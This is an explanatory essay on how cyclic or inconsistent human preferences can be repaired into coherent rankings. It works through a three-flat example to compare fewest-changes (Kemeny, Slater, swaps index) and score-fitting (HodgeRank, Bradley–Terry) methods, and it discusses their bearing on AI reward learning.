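# When inconsistent human preferences can be made coherent in more than one way

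## Why inconsistent choices do not determine one utility function

Economists and philosophers describe what people want in terms of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. If someone's preferences are consistent, they yield a ranking of the options from most to least preferred, and a utility function, which gives each option a number so that a preferred option always has the higher one. Much of economics models people as if each had such a function and chose the available option with the highest number. Many AI researchers use the same model when they try to teach a machine what someone wants.

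People's actual choices are often inconsistent. They can form a cycle, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. They can also show a preference reversal, in which a person's preference between two options changes when only the setting or the form of the question does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest. If the choice is between the last apple in the basket and nothing, she takes nothing. If there is also an orange, she takes the apple.

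A repair is any procedure that turns inconsistent choices like these into a coherent ranking or utility function. Many repairs exist, and two repairs of the same choices can rank different options first. An AI that acts for someone, or the company that builds it, may therefore affect what that person gets just by using one repair rather than another.

### Why no utility function fits a cycle

No utility function can represent a cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first two preferences require u(A) to be greater than u(B) and u(B) to be greater than u(C), so u(A) must be greater than u(C). The third requires u(C) to be greater than u(A), which contradicts this.

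A utility function exists only if preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for every pair of options, the person prefers one or counts the two as equal. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are also enough, because we can define each option's utility as the number of options it is at least as good as.

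Reversals conflict with a single utility function more directly, since it would have to rank taking the dinner guest's apple both above and below taking nothing. Describing the options more finely removes the conflict, because "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there is other fruit" can then have separate utilities. That seems right for the guest, who cares about manners. But the same method could explain away any reversal, by treating each new setting as a new option. The resulting utility function would list past choices and give no guidance about the next one.

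Even careful choices can form a cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, which no utility function reflects even approximately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Schumm, in which someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive to her, so she has a good reason for each choice.

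### Three flats

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats. A is the cheapest, B is the quietest and C is the nearest to work. In each of 20 rounds, the person chooses once between each pair. In total, they choose A over B 13 times, B over C 15 times, and C over A 12 times.

The person chose A over B 13 times to 7, B over C 15 times to 5, and C over A 12 times to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The margin for a pair is how many more times the person chose one option than the other, so the margins are 6 for A over B, 10 for B over C and 4 for C over A.

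What changes between rounds is the context, meaning the setting, framing or state of mind in which someone chooses. In 8 rounds the person is thinking of money, in 7 of noise and in 5 of travel. Each context has its own coherent order, and the counts follow from them:

| Context | Rounds | Order | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 8 | A, B, C | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Noise | 7 | B, C, A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
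| Travel | 5 | C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | | 13 | 15 | 12 |

No single round contains a cycle. Only the totals do.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give an example with the same structure in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A dissertation adviser meets her student three times a week, each time at whichever of two places is closer to the room where she has just taught. Her choices form a cycle, with a two-thirds majority on every pair. Yet she always follows one rule, choosing the closer place, and ranking places by their distance from a given room cannot produce a cycle. The psychologists call this variability, because her preferences change from day to day, and distinguish it from structural inconsistency, where the preferences a person holds at one moment violate the rules of coherence.

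They also give a test that is easy to apply to the flats. A coherent order can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so over 20 coherent rounds the three counts can add up to at most 40. For the flats they add up to 13 + 15 + 12 = 40, exactly the limit. If one more choice had followed the cycle, at least one round would have had to include all three statements, which is circular.

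Because the totals are at the limit, every round must agree with exactly two of the statements, and only the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do that. Someone who saw only the totals, but knew that each round was coherent, could therefore work out that the three orders occurred 8, 7 and 5 times. They still could not work out how much money, noise and travel *ought* to count, because 8, 7 and 5 are only the number of times each was on the person's mind.

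Researchers disagree about how many real cycles are like this. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data from more than 20 studies and found violations of their test only about as often as chance would produce them. They concluded that preferences appear to be generally transitive. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) argue otherwise in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. People decide more slowly and make more errors when two options are close in value, so if cycles were mostly noise, they should usually include a slow choice. In two sets of experiments with lotteries, about 54% and 90% of the cycles consisted of fast choices only. A stricter version of the analysis, which also allows for people whose preferences vary between coherent orders, still left a substantial share of cycles that neither noise nor variation explained. The argument assumes that response times indicate how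 strong a preference is, but that link is well established.

Both sorts of inconsistency probably exist, then, and they differ in how they can be repaired. The flat-hunter's choices can be separated into coherent contexts, so a repair can work on those contexts, but this isn't possible for someone with the ornament boxes, who has no contexts to separate.

### Which kind of non-uniqueness matters

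Even coherent preferences do not fix a single utility function. If someone prefers flat A to B and B to C, the utilities 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 5, 0. With either set, the person would take A if choosing a flat outright.

The two sets of utilities can lead to different choices once chance is involved. Suppose the choice is between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Both options are worth 2 on the first set, but on the second, B is worth 5 and the coin toss is worth 50. Decisions under risk therefore require the numbers to carry more information, and fewer changes to them are harmless. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) note in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that two utility functions then express the same preferences if and only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. The utilities 37, 27, 17 lead to the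 same decisions as 3, 2, 1 in every case, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hotter.

Non-uniqueness of this sort is only a difference in units. Inconsistent choices produce a different kind, because the repaired utilities rank the options differently and so lead to different decisions. For the flats, the repair that contradicts the fewest recorded choices puts A first. The Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and treats the chance of choosing one option over another as a logistic function of the difference in their scores, puts B first. Changing the units cannot remove this disagreement, so which flat the person rents depends on which method is used.

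For this model, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates the two kinds by summing the log odds of the choices round each cycle. Scores that reproduce all the choice frequencies exist if and only if every sum is zero, and they are then unique except for a harmless constant added to all of them. For the flats, the sum is ln(13/7) + ln(15/5) + ln(12/8), or about 2.1, so every set of scores gets some of the frequencies wrong. Which ones it gets wrong depends partly on how often the person faced each pair, which reflects the questions asked rather than what the person wants.

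### Where repairs leave a choice open

One reason a repair may not be unique is that a single method can produce a tie. Suppose the flat-hunter had compared each pair only once and chosen A over B, B over C and C over A. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would each contradict exactly one of those choices. A repair that minimizes contradictions would return all three, each with a different flat at the top. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on repairing preferences with the mathematics of graphs, allows for this by defining a repair as a map from inconsistent preferences to a *set* of consistent ones, which may have more than one member. In the full example, the unequal margins break the tie, but that helps only if the margins are meaningful. The smallest, 12 choices out of 20, is fairly weak evidence of a preference, since a fair coin lands heads at least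 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

Methods can also disagree with each other, even when each gives one clear answer. A method called HodgeRank fits scores to the same three single choices by least squares. The choices balance out, so all three flats get the same score. This implies that the person is indifferent between the flats, whereas another method gives three strict rankings, and the three choices give no reason to prefer either result.

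A repair has to give each context some weight, even if nobody notices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data. It proves that standard preference-learning methods combine hidden contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how it does against all the alternatives taken together. If the record of the flats held only the totals, those methods would weight money, noise and travel by 8, 7 and 5 only because those were the numbers of rounds. Enough extra weight on travel would put C first.

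When a repair settles one pair at a time, the result depends on the order in which someone raises or settles the conflicts. This is called path dependence. For example, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Settling A over B and B over C first implies, by transitivity, that A beats C, so A ranks first. Starting with B over C and C over A puts B first, and starting with C over A and A over B puts C first.

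### Conflicts and gaps

Inconsistent preferences are easy to confuse with incomplete ones because both can leave more than one possible ranking. Suppose the person prefers A to B and A to C but has never compared B with C. Two rankings are possible, and neither contradicts the person's choices. With the cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one choice. Learning how the person compares B with C would settle which ranking is right in the first case, but resolving the cycle requires disregarding at least one choice.

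Gaps in preferences are also often less urgent to resolve than cycles. Someone who knows that A is best does not need to rank the other options, but a cycle among the top options leaves no best option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gaps in preferences. Some can be filled in only one way, because the person already has a preference about B and C and would discover it on reflection. Others could be filled in several ways, and the outcome is undetermined until the person makes up their mind. Others may never be filled, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps that could be filled in several ways raise much the same worry as conflicts do, because whoever frames the question may influence the answer.

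Statistics on how ambiguous repairs are can combine the effects of cycles and missing comparisons. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts the nearest consistent rankings for every possible pattern of preferences among a few options. With three options, only about 28% of patterns have a single nearest ranking, and with five options under 10% do. But many of these patterns have missing comparisons, and one has no comparisons at all, so every ranking is equally near to it. If each pair of three options has exactly one winner, there are eight patterns. Six are already rankings, and the other two are cycles with three nearest rankings each. Most of the ambiguity for three options therefore does not come from cycles.

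### Why an AI might need a single utility function

A person can live with cyclic preferences for years, but an AI that acts for that person has to choose something, often among options the person has never seen. It can use a utility function to compare them, and designers can check the AI against the same function. Sourbut and colleagues, for instance, measure how well an AI agent is aligned with the person it serves by putting both utility functions on a common scale and taking the distance between them. If three different utility functions describe the person equally well, this method gives three different distances for the same AI.

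Another reason is that cyclic preferences can cost money. In a standard example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After six swaps she has stamp A again and is 60 cents poorer. An AI that copied her preferences faithfully could lose her money much faster. This assumes, as the example does, that she would keep paying regardless of her earlier swaps.

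Current methods for training language models fit a reward model, usually of the Bradley–Terry kind, to people's choices between pairs of answers, giving each answer a single score. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, and found a cyclic component too large for sampling noise to explain. Developers are therefore fitting single scores to data that no single score can match. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about pooled preferences in general. Because the Chatbot Arena votes come from many people, they do not show that any one voter has cyclic preferences.

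Some researchers deny that a single utility function is needed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes ways to train a model directly on pairwise preferences, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences and utilities are the right target.

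## Dropping the fewest comparisons

One natural way to repair inconsistent choices is to keep as many of them as possible. The fewest-changes repair selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded choices, or several rankings if they tie. If a person's choices form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, and a ranking that contradicts fewer seems closer to what the person wants.

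### From arrows to a ranking

The repair is easiest to follow as a drawing. Each option is a point, and for each pair the person has compared, an arrow runs from the preferred option to the other. A cycle is a loop of arrows that leads back to its starting point.

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop. The repair deletes the smallest such set, called a *minimum* feedback arc set. With no loops left, at least one option has no arrow pointing at it. The repair puts that option first in the ranking, removes it from the drawing, and repeats these steps to fill each following place until every option is ranked. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that this procedure finds exactly the rankings that require adding or deleting the fewest arrows.

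When the flats form a cycle with one choice for each pair, deleting any one of the three arrows removes the cycle and produces one of the three tied rankings. For example, deleting the arrow from C to A leaves the ranking A-B-C.

If the person never compared two options, both may have nothing pointing at them at once, which causes a tie at the next stage.

### Counting every choice

An arrow shows which option won a comparison but not by how much. The flat-hunter made 60 choices in all, so we can instead count how many of the 60 each ranking contradicts:

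| Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A | Total contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 7 | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| B-C-A | 13 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| C-A-B | 7 | 15 | 8 | 30 |
| B-A-C | 13 | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| A-C-B | 7 | 15 | 12 | 34 |
| C-B-A | 13 | 15 | 8 | 36 |

The tie is gone, and flat A comes first.

*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves a shortcut for these totals that works for any number of options. A ranking's total is the number of minority choices across all pairs, here 7 + 5 + 8 = 20, plus the margin of every majority the ranking reverses. A-B-C reverses only the majority for C over A, which has a margin of 4, so its total is 24. In a cycle of three options, the repair therefore always reverses the majority with the smallest margin.

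A-B-C is the order the flat-hunter follows when thinking of money. Any two of the orders for money, noise and travel differ on exactly two pairs, so a ranking that copies one of them contradicts no choices in that context's rounds and two in every other round. For money, that makes 2 × 12 = 24 contradicted choices. The repair therefore returns the order of whichever context came up most often, and the other 12 rounds have no influence on the result. If the person had been thinking of noise instead of money in one of the 20 rounds, B-C-A would have won, with 24 contradicted choices to 26 for A-B-C.

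A Slater ranking reverses the fewest arrows, and a Kemeny ranking contradicts the fewest individual choices. The Kemeny rule comes from voting, where each voter submits a full ranking, but it applies to the flats if we treat each round as a ballot. Finding either ranking is a case of the linear ordering problem, which allows any weights on the pairs (*Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, 2026).

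Counting reversed majority preferences and counting contradicted individual choices can lead to very different rankings. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) gives an example in which one person chooses three times between each pair of four options, w, x, y and z. The person always chooses x over y, x over z, y over z and z over w, but chooses w over x and w over y only two times out of three. The only Slater ranking is w-x-y-z, because it reverses just one majority preference, z over w, even though the person chose z all three times. Minimizing contradicted individual choices instead gives x-y-z-w, which moves w from first to last. This ranking contradicts four choices, while w-x-y-z contradicts five.

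Maas and colleagues were developing a method for patients with cancer of the larynx, who had to choose between radiotherapy and surgery. Of the eight patients who completed the repeated comparisons, three made intransitive choices. For such a patient, reversing the fewest preferences could mean overriding one they had stated every time to keep two they were unsure about. Kemeny's count seems better in this respect, if repeated choices are available.

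### How often several rankings tie

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* measures how common ties are when each arrow counts once. Its author generated every possible drawing of arrows with up to five options, and samples of drawings with six and seven. The table compares the results with the figures for drawings in which every pair has exactly one winner:

| Options | Average number of nearest rankings, all drawings | Only one nearest ranking, all drawings | Average, every pair compared | Only one, every pair compared |
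|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% | 2.0 | 59% |
| 6 | 18.1 (sample) | 6% | – | – |
| 7 | 36.4 (sample) | 4% | – | – |

The sample for seven options contains only 1,580 drawings, so its figures are rough. Still, the average nearly doubles with each added option. The author conjectures that it grows without limit but could not prove this.

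The figures for all drawings greatly overstate how often *conflict* causes a tie, because they include drawings with missing comparisons. They also include drawings with arrows both ways between two options, or with an arrow from an option to itself.

When every pair has one winner, ties are much rarer, and some of them don't affect the choice of a best option. If someone clearly likes one flat best and has a cycle among the other three, three rankings tie, but all of them put the same flat on top. The tied rankings disagree about the best option in 2 of the 8 possible patterns with three options, 8 of the 64 with four, and 304 of the 1,024 with five. These shares also treat every pattern as equally likely, but real people's choices are usually closer to coherent than a random pattern, so they should tie less often.

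The number of tied rankings can still be large. Suppose someone has twelve options in four groups of three, prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one, and has cyclic preferences within each group. Dropping any one of the three comparisons in a cycle repairs it, so 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rankings tie. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* gives an upper limit on such ties. If each pair of options is joined by an arrow from the preferred one to the other, the limit is the largest possible number of routes that follow the arrows and visit each option once. Every Slater ranking, meaning one that drops the fewest comparisons, is such a route, because if two neighbours in the ranking went against their arrow, swapping them would remove a contradiction without creating another.

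### Overturning preferences that were coherent

A person's preferences may be coherent among fruits and among dairy products, but not over food in general. We might reasonably hope that a repair leaves the order of the fruits alone. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tests this by identifying every coherent set of options that cannot be enlarged without becoming incoherent, then checking whether the repair preserves the order within each set.

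Sometimes every nearest ranking reverses at least one preference in a coherent set. In the small example from Maas and colleagues, the preference for z over w is coherent on its own, but adding either x or y to the pair creates a loop. The only Slater ranking reverses the preference for z over w. The essay describes how to construct similar cases in which the repair changes preferences within a coherent set of any size.

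On average, though, the repair does fairly well. With five options, it preserves the order of 97% of these coherent sets, averaged over the tied rankings and all drawings. HodgeRank, the least-squares method, preserves 93%. With seven options, the figures are 93% and 83%, both from samples. For either method, there are drawings with as few as four options in which none of these sets keeps its order. These averages again include drawings with missing comparisons, so they are more useful for comparing the two methods than for predicting what would happen to a particular person.

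A method could try to protect every coherent set by returning enough rankings that each set survives in at least one. The essay proves that the number of rankings needed can grow exponentially with the number of options. Protecting more coherent sets would therefore make it less clear which option is best.

If the person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, every nearest ranking keeps the whole group on top. Suppose the flat-hunter also considers a damp flat D, and prefers each of the other three to it. The cycle leaves the order of A, B and C open, but every nearest ranking puts D last. Whoever runs the repair can therefore exploit a tie only among options that the person's choices have not already separated in this way.

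### Choices from longer menus

People often choose from more than two options at once, and arrows between pairs do not capture this well. Houtman and Maks's 1985 version for such data discards the fewest observations needed for one ranking to explain all the rest. Each observation is a menu and the person's choice from it.

This version can also tie. Ribeiro, in *Comparative Rationality*, describes a friend in a bar who picks beer a from a menu of a, b and c. When offered only two beers, the friend picks a over b, c over b, and c over a. Discarding the choice from the full menu leaves the ranking c, a, b, from best to worst. Discarding the choice of c over a leaves a, c, b. Each repair drops one observation, so the method doesn't settle whether the friend likes a or c best. This is a preference reversal much like the dinner guest's, because adding b to the menu changes the choice from c to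 a. Ribeiro treats the largest coherent collections of menus as possible guides to what a person prefers, and there can be several.

The Houtman–Maks method counts a discarded choice once, however bad the choice looks on the final ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a finer count, the swaps index. If a ranking puts three available options above the one the person chose, that observation requires three swaps, since the chosen option would have to move past all three. In symbols, let f(A, a) be the share of all observations in which the person faced menu A and chose a. For a ranking P, the total is

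Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where the sum runs over all the observations. The swaps index is the lowest total that any ranking achieves, and the ranking that achieves it is the swaps preference. With menus of two, each contradicted choice requires exactly one swap, so the method is the same as Kemeny's. For the flats, the swaps preference is A-B-C and the index is 24/60, or 0.4.

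With longer menus, the two counts can rank people differently. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both to an earlier experiment in which children and adults each chose from 11 menus of goods. Dropping two of participant 119's choices makes the rest coherent, but those two choices require five swaps in total. Participant 60 needs three choices dropped, but each requires only one swap. Participant 60 is therefore less consistent by the Houtman–Maks count, while participant 119 is less consistent by the swaps index.

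The Houtman–Maks and swaps indices can also disagree about what someone wants most. Suppose a person is choosing among three flats, A, B and C. When all three are available, they choose C three times. When only two are available, they choose A over C twice, B over C twice and A over B five times. The Houtman–Maks repair is the ranking A-B-C, which requires discarding only the three choices from the full menu. But this ranking puts both A and B above C, so each of those choices requires two swaps, for a total of six. The ranking C-A-B requires only four swaps, so C is the best flat under the swaps index.

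### Why frequencies remove ties but not disagreement

Apesteguia and Ballester respond to the worry about ties by proving that almost every possible set of choice frequencies has a single swaps preference. The exceptions have measure zero, so a set of frequencies drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them.

The total number of swaps for a ranking is a weighted sum of the frequencies. Two rankings tie only if their sums are equal, which happens only on an infinitely thin slice of the possible frequencies. There are finitely many pairs of rankings, so the slices containing all the ties have no volume even when combined. For the flats, A-B-C and B-C-A would tie only if the margins for A over B and C over A were equal, but they are 6 and 4.

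This reply works well for large data sets but is weaker for small ones, because real frequencies come from whole numbers of choices. If the flat-hunter had chosen A over B 12 times instead of 13, both margins would have been 4, and A-B-C and B-C-A would have tied at 25 contradictions each. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that ties no longer have measure zero if each menu appears only once, but they show that ties become vanishingly rare as the number of options grows.

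A unique answer can also be unstable. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) proves that an arbitrarily small change in the frequencies can turn the only Kemeny ranking into its exact reverse. The proof uses someone who chooses almost at random but, in every pair, very slightly favours the option that is higher in a fixed order. Shifting each frequency to just the other side of one half reverses the whole ranking. The repair gives a single ranking both before and after the shift, but which one it gives depends on a difference too small to measure.

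The bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns one method at a time. It shows that two rankings rarely get the same score on the same count, but different counts can still favour different rankings. For example, the swaps index puts flat A first and the Bradley–Terry model puts B first, both without a tie. More data would make each result more certain, but the two methods would still disagree if the frequencies stayed the same.

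Even within the fewest-changes family, someone has to set the weights. Apesteguia and Ballester describe a general version of their index in which an analyst can make some contradictions count for more than others. If the analyst makes contradicting a choice between C and A count 1.6 times as much as contradicting any other choice, the weighted margin for C over A rises from 4 to 6.4. That exceeds the margin of 6 for A over B, so the repair now keeps C over A, drops A over B, and puts B first. This version would also almost never produce a tie.

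Weighting by frequency can have the same effect without anyone deciding on it, because asking one question more often can change the result even if the person's preferences stay the same. If the person had faced the choice between C and A 40 times, and chosen C 24 times and A 16 times, the proportion would be the same as before. But the margin would be 8, and B would win with 34 contradictions to 36.

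Choosing between the counts therefore requires an argument from outside the data. Apesteguia and Ballester give two such arguments: a set of axioms that only the swaps index satisfies, and a proof that the index recovers a person's true preferences under several models of error.

### When the best ranking is too hard to find

Three flats have only six possible rankings, which are easy to check. Ten options have about 3.6 million, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Good algorithms avoid checking them all. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the swaps preference is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, for which many exact and approximate methods exist. A shortlist of flats is easy to handle, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the answer in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. An AI that ranks thousands of possible outcomes may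 have to settle for an approximation.

Madarasi shows that the problem is hard even when there are only three rankings to combine, such as those from a person's three coherent contexts, each counted once. Two contexts are easier to combine, but they produce ties, because every ranking that respects what the two contexts agree on is equally good. If money and noise counted equally and nothing else mattered, the flat-hunter's two orders would agree only that B is better than C, so A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A would tie.

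Both difficulties disappear if every pair has a majority larger than two thirds in a set of coherent rounds. The majorities then cannot form a cycle, and they give the only best ranking. For the flats, each pair would need a majority of at least 14 choices out of 20, and only B over C, with 15, has one.

Checking an answer is also hard. Madarasi proves that deciding whether a given ranking is one of the best, or the only best one, is coNP-complete. If a company claims to have found the ranking closest to a customer's choices, a critic who has a better one can refute the claim by counting the choices each ranking contradicts. The company has, in general, no comparably quick way to confirm it.

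Finding out which options could come first is at least as difficult. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that deciding whether an option tops *some* Slater ranking is as hard as any problem a computer could solve quickly if it could get answers to a batch of NP questions all at once. Some exact methods, including one from *Median linear orders* (1989), return every tied ranking. When there is a tie, a program that stops at the first best ranking it finds hides the tie, and its search order determines the winner.

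Different shortcuts for finding an approximate repair lead to different rankings, so the shortcut is a further choice to make. A ranking can also contradict almost as few choices as the best one and still put a different option on top. For the flats, B-C-A contradicts only two more of the 60 choices than A-B-C does.

Maas and colleagues tested a shortcut that accepts the strongest preferences first and overrules weaker ones that conflict with them. They simulated people who had a true order but sometimes chose against it. With five or seven options, the shortcut nearly always found a Slater ranking. With 11 options it did so about 81% of the time, and with 15 only about half the time. They thought the strength of a preference mattered more than the number of reversals, so they did not regard this as a failure.

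But they also report a case where the shortcut does much worse than the exact repair. A person compares 101 options, choosing 11 times between each pair. Their choices always follow the same order for 100 of the options. The remaining option, w, beats the favourite of those 100 by 7 choices to 4 but loses to each of the other 99 by 6 to 5. The shortcut accepts the 7 to 4 result before the 6 to 5 results, so it ranks w above everything and overturns 99 narrow majorities. The exact repair puts w last and overturns only one majority.

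## Fitting scores to all the comparisons

A score-fitting repair treats every comparison as partly right, whereas a fewest-changes repair keeps most of them and discards the rest. Score fitting gives each option a number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers match the person's choices as closely as possible. The more strongly someone prefers B to C, the further B's score should be above C's.

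HodgeRank fits scores to the comparisons by least squares, the same method that fits a straight line to scattered points. The Bradley–Terry model fits scores that determine the probability of one option being preferred to another. For the flats, both methods rank B first, although the repair that changed the fewest comparisons ranked A first.

### Splitting the margins in two

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method developed for data such as film ratings, where most people have rated only a few items. For each pair of options, the error is the margin minus the difference between the two scores. HodgeRank finds the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

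If every pair counts equally and none is missing, a shortcut for finding each option's score is to add up its margins against the others, counting losses as negative, and divide by the number of options. Flat A beats B by 6 and loses to C by 4, so its score is (6 − 4)/3 = 2/3. B scores (10 − 6)/3 = 4/3, and C scores (4 − 10)/3 = −2. The ranking is therefore B-A-C.

| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Circulating part |
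|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | −2/3 | 20/3 |
| B over C | 10 | 10/3 | 20/3 |
| C over A | 4 | −8/3 | 20/3 |

Differences in scores add up to zero round a loop, because the loop ends at the score where it began. The margins add up to 20, so the errors must also add up to 20, whatever the scores are. Least squares spreads the errors evenly over the three pairs, giving 20/3 each. These errors are the circulating part of the margins, and they favour no flat, since each flat gains 20/3 against one rival and loses 20/3 to the other. HodgeRank discards this part and ranks the flats by what remains.

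The person chose A over B 13 times out of 20, but HodgeRank still puts B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A. The ranking B-A-C contradicts 30 of the 60 choices, six more than A-B-C does. B's lead is so small that A and B would have swapped scores if the person had chosen A over B 14 times instead of 13.

A theorem by Saari and Merlin, which Jiang and colleagues cite, limits how far the two repairs can disagree. It relates the Kemeny ranking to the Borda count, and HodgeRank reproduces the Borda count when all pairs count equally. If either method ranks X first and Y last, the other must also rank X above Y, so HodgeRank could not have put flat C above flat A. The theorem also shows that there are no other constraints, so with a long list of options the two rankings can be almost entirely different.

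### How much the scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues measure inconsistency by dividing the sum of the squared circulating parts by the sum of the squared margins. For the flats this cyclicity ratio is 133.3/152, or about 88%, and the scores account for the other 12%. Between A and B, the circulating part is ten times as large as the difference in scores, and even between B and C it is twice as large.

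Jiang and colleagues, who developed the method, think a ranking should always come with a measure like this. They argue that when the circulating part is large, there is no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycle. By their standard, B's first place means very little.

A low ratio can also mislead. Suppose the person also compares each flat 20 times with the damp flat D and rejects D every time. The scores become 5.5 for A, 6 for B, 3.5 for C and −15 for D. The cyclicity ratio falls from 88% to about 10%, but only because the large, consistent margins against D now make up most of the total. The choice between A, B and C is no clearer.

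For this reason, Jiang and colleagues also look at where the inconsistency lies. They separate inconsistency in loops of three options (triangles) from inconsistency in longer loops that no combination of triangles explains. If nearly all the inconsistency is in the triangles, a ranking may be reliable for options ranked far apart but not for those ranked close together. In their example, gourmets disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first.

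### Why the solution is unique

The three margins for the flats define a point in three-dimensional space, (6, 10, 4). Scores can reproduce only the points whose coordinates add up to zero, and these form a plane. HodgeRank takes the point on the plane nearest to the margins, and a plane has only one nearest point. The fewest-changes repair can have more than one answer, because rankings are separate from one another and two of them can be equally near.

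The solution is unique for any number of options, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every option to every other, except that adding a constant to all the scores leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Uniqueness depends on squaring the errors. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the sum of their absolute sizes, which is less sensitive to a few extreme comparisons. For the flats, the errors must add up to 20, so under this measure any way of dividing 20 among the three pairs without negative errors is equally good. A is the best flat if the whole error is on C over A, B is the best if it is on A over B, and C is the best if it is on B over C.

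Even when the scores are unique, options can tie, as they do in the cycle of three single choices. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* accepts such ties to keep the method fast. Requiring a strict ranking would mean considering every way of breaking the ties, which for *n* equal options gives *n*! rankings. Part of HodgeRank's advantage over the fewest-changes repair is that it can rate options as equally good.

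### Weights and scales

The solution is unique only once someone chooses a weight for each pair, and that choice can change which option wins. Jiang and colleagues usually weight a pair by the number of comparisons, but they write that this choice "is not intended to be rigid" and that the weights could reflect how important each comparison is. Giving a pair more weight reduces its error and shifts the inconsistency onto other pairs. In a loop of three, the errors are inversely proportional to the weights, so a pair with twice the weight of the others has half their error.

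The analyst also has to choose how to measure the strength of a preference. Jiang and colleagues list four measures: differences between ratings, ratios of ratings, differences between the shares of choices, and log odds. The log odds are the logarithm of the number of times a person chose one option divided by the number of times they chose the other.

This decision can change the winner too. Suppose the person had chosen A over B 16 times out of 20, B over C 19 times, and C over A 11 times. The margins are 12, 18 and 2, and HodgeRank puts A first, with a score of 3.3 to B's 2. The log odds are about 1.39, 2.94 and 0.20. HodgeRank puts B first when it uses these instead, with 0.52 to A's 0.40, because the logarithmic scale gives extra importance to near-unanimous results like 19 to 1.

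When Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Netflix film ratings, they left out the log odds because these gave poor results and nothing suggested that a logarithmic scale was relevant. That judgement may be reasonable for films, but it did not come from the ratings alone.

Different methods of fitting scores can also produce different rankings. *Pairwise ranking* (Tran, 2011) compares HodgeRank with two other methods. The principal eigenvector method, which businesses use for decisions with several criteria, scores an option by how strongly it beats the others and gives more weight to wins over high-scoring options. The tropical eigenvector method minimizes the largest error. Tran proves that for any two of these three methods and any two rankings of the same four or more options, including exact opposites, some set of comparisons makes one method produce the first ranking and the other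 method produce the second.

This proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. With only three flats, minimizing the largest error gives the same scores as HodgeRank, because three errors that add up to 20 have the smallest maximum when they are equal.

### What the Bradley–Terry model returns for a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice with the logistic function:

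P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952.

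Developers want a single number for each answer because the reward models they use to train language models can also score answers that nobody has compared.

The Bradley–Terry model is this simple because it rules out most patterns of choice. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the model has only nine numbers to adjust, since adding a constant to all ten scores doesn't change any of these probabilities.

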